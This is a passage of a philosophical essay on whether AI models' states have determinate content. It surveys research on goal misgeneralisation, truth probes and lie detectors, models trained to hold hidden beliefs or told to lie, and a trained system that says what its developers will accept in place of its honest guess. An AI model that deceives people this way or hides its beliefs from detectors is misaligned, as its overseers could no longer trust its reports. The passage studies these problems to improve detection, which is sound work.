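Their remedy is a second program that chooses the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it gets more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. A perfect version of this method provably prevents the problem within the range of levels it can choose from. Existing versions helped, but they failed when the levels that reveal the problem were too rare to find, and sometimes when the program misestimated the best possible score.

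This method can't distinguish between the cheese and undetached cheese parts as candidate goals. The mouse reaches one exactly when it reaches the other, so α is 0 for every possible set of levels. But the mouse gets the cheese in either case, so nothing needs correcting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of a system learning the wrong lesson from training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of this kind depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error that would make an AI catastrophically dangerous. But newer systems can show milder errors of the same kind. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal, but was also swayed by goal-like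 objects that served no purpose in the task. The paper suggests that the agent had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

### True, or only widely believed?

A *probe* is a small program that learns, from labelled examples, to classify sentences as true or false using only a language model's internal activity. A reliable probe could reveal when a model outputs a sentence that it represents as false. But the labels have to be right, so researchers choose sentences whose truth or falsity hardly anyone disputes. A probe could therefore classify nearly all of them correctly by detecting whether most people believe them.

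Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list many such rivals to "true", including "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". They also found evidence that the problem was real, since their probes classified about 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements correctly but only 37 to 41 per cent of their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the scientific negations to only 53 to 60 per cent.

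Another method uses no labels. It looks for a score that is close to 1 for one sentence in each pair of opposites and close to 0 for the other. Truth fits this pattern, but so does "most people believe this", at least for questions on which most people agree. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the score often depended only on which sentence contained a "not".

Later work has ruled out some of these rivals:

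- **Lacking a negation.** *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones.
- **Being likely text.** Some true sentences are unlikely to occur. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on sets where truth and likelihood pulled apart, and that probes trained on truth generalised much better.
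- **Being what the user expects.** Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement would now go against the user's expectations. Probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than guessing here. But a probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on all of them, so the model's activity does contain a signal that separates the two.
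- **Being what the speaker would believe.** Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training a model on examples of the character's speech raised the score of such period beliefs by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character almost every time they asked who it was.

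None of these tests separates "true" from "widely believed today". *The Geometry of Truth* acknowledges this limitation in its own statements, which were simple and uncontroversial. The period beliefs used by Sturgeon and colleagues are false, but few people hold them now, so they can't separate the two either. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track something like coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

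Teaching a model a falsehood that nobody believes comes closer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that standard probes classify many of these implanted falsehoods as true, which suggests that the probes don't simply detect what people actually believe. (Probes designed to find the implanted falsehoods could still pick out all but the most plausible.) But a model that has learned a falsehood may also have learned, wrongly, that everyone accepts it. A more direct test would be to teach a model about an invented country where most people hold a certain false belief, and then see how a probe classifies that belief.

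Even a probe that detects truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle always gets stock prices wrong. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but these aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares. So a belief has to be something the model itself uses. Ying and colleagues tested for such use by changing the model's activity along the directions their probes had found. Changes along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident of correct answers, while changes along the general direction made it slightly worse. The signal that best separates truth from its rivals may therefore play little part in producing the model's answers.

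It is also hard to test for belief without assuming an answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The study then discards every question the assistant gets wrong, so on the remaining questions the model's belief always matches the truth. To avoid this, Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely instructed to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

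Some ordinary ambiguities may remain after any amount of training on behaviour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers, who have the same report, want its best guess about sunshine, which the report doesn't mention. An honest system, which gives its best guess, and a system that predicts which answer the developers would accept will give the same answers wherever the developers judge correctly. They differ only where the developers would be mistaken and so can't give correct feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

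The two systems still pass the behavioural test, because they would give different answers about the sunshine. Someone with another instrument could find out which system they had. But no instrument would show whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't, because shuffling what the words refer to leaves every sentence's truth value the same.

### A proof that checks whatever its words refer to

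*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old *invariant subspace problem*. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never takes a vector out of it. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the one that contains only zero. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

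A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier lines by fixed rules. These rules concern the form of each line, not what its words refer to. For example, "Felix is a cat" follows from "Felix is on Mat" and "Whatever is on Mat is a cat". In the shuffled language, "Felix" refers to the cherry instead of the cat, but the conclusion still follows. The same is true of a derivation with thousands of lines. If the rules are sound, its conclusion is true on every interpretation that makes its axioms true, including any on which all the words for operators refer to numbers.

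The indeterminacy that Quine described does not reduce a model's ability to prove theorems. Even if there is no fact about whether the model's states represent operators or some systematic substitute for them, the model still writes the same proof and the checker still accepts it. Mathematicians also still get an answer to the question they asked, because they read the theorem in the same language they used to ask the question.

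An ordinary mistake about meaning would matter a great deal. A *closed* subspace contains the limit of every converging sequence of its vectors. If the formal definition had left out the word "closed", every operator would have an invariant subspace, and no counterexample could exist. To find such a subspace, one can take any nonzero vector, apply the operator repeatedly, and collect all finite sums of multiples of the vector and the results. The operator never takes a vector out of this collection, which never fills the whole space. If the definition had instead covered Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces, the checker could have accepted a correct proof of something already known, since Per Enflo and Charles Read built counterexamples for some Banach spaces decades ago. A proof checker doesn't catch such errors, but a mathematician who reads the definitions can.

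Ordinary ambiguity therefore has practical effects. People can reduce it, though not always remove it, by moving the coin, testing popular falsehoods or reading the definitions. But whether a thought is about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts has no effect on behaviour, so tests won't detect the difference and users won't be harmed by it.

### What could still be at stake

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can accept all of this, because their theory is about what thoughts are and doesn't predict behavior. They can also say that a system whose states have no determinate content of their own lacks something important. It may produce a proof without understanding it and print a theorem without asserting it. If so, nobody asserted the new theorem about operators until a person read the proof and endorsed it. This wouldn't affect whether the operator exists, but it could affect who deserves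 credit for a result or blame for an error.

Sincerity may be the most important of these, because people want to know whether a model is lying to them. Sincerity requires only that a speaker's statement match their belief, and the two can match even if both are indeterminate. On any interpretation where the model's belief is about undetached rabbit parts, its statement is too. So this kind of indeterminacy doesn't stop a model from being sincere, just as it didn't make people's reports of their own thoughts false.

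The stronger view, that an unconscious system's states have no content at all, rules out both sincerity and lying, since the system would have no beliefs to express or contradict. But a model could still have an internal state that tracked whether a bridge was safe and print the opposite, which would be just as dangerous. Engineers would have the same reasons to look for that state whether or not they called the output a lie.

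### Can content matter if it has no effects?

If states without content can do all this, it is less clear what content contributes. Pitt thinks that unconscious processes, like those that move a practised pianist's fingers, can fit content without having any, because conscious thinking has trained them. A defender of his view could extend this to language models, since conscious people wrote the text they were trained on. That would explain how a system with no thoughts could find a proof.

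The obvious reply is that content without effects explains nothing. If a contentless process can do a sum, the content of a conscious thought seems unnecessary for getting the answer. Fred Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The meaning of her words doesn't break the glass, because the same sound would have broken it even if it had meant nothing. Likewise, if physical causes are enough to move a speaker's lips, and the physical facts leave open whether the speaker means rabbits or rabbit parts, then which they mean makes no difference to what they say, even when they say that they definitely mean rabbits.

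Defenders can answer, as they did about plus, that content sets the standard for an answer rather than producing it. A complete account of the causes would explain why the man who forgets to carry writes 115, but not why 115 is a mistake. A standard can make 115 a mistake without causing anything, just as the rules of chess can make a move illegal without moving the pieces. This is a good answer to the charge that content would be idle, but it doesn't show that experience sets the standard.

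Rival theories have a similar problem. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends partly on its history. Swampman has no such history, but he would move and talk exactly as Davidson did. Editing Othello-GPT's internal states changed its moves, as Goldstein and Levinstein can point out, but only the present state acts on the rest of the network, whatever history gave it its content.

Content seems to explain behaviour in everyday cases. A man in a garage reaches for the cabinet because he thinks his wrench is in it, and he would have reached for the bench if he had thought the wrench was there. The explanation works because the two thoughts lead to different actions, as they do with the coin and the right-hand end. Replacing "wrench" with "undetached wrench parts" affects neither the explanation nor what he does. So the part of content that explains behaviour is the part that the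 behavioural test can detect, and the determinacy premise requires more than that.
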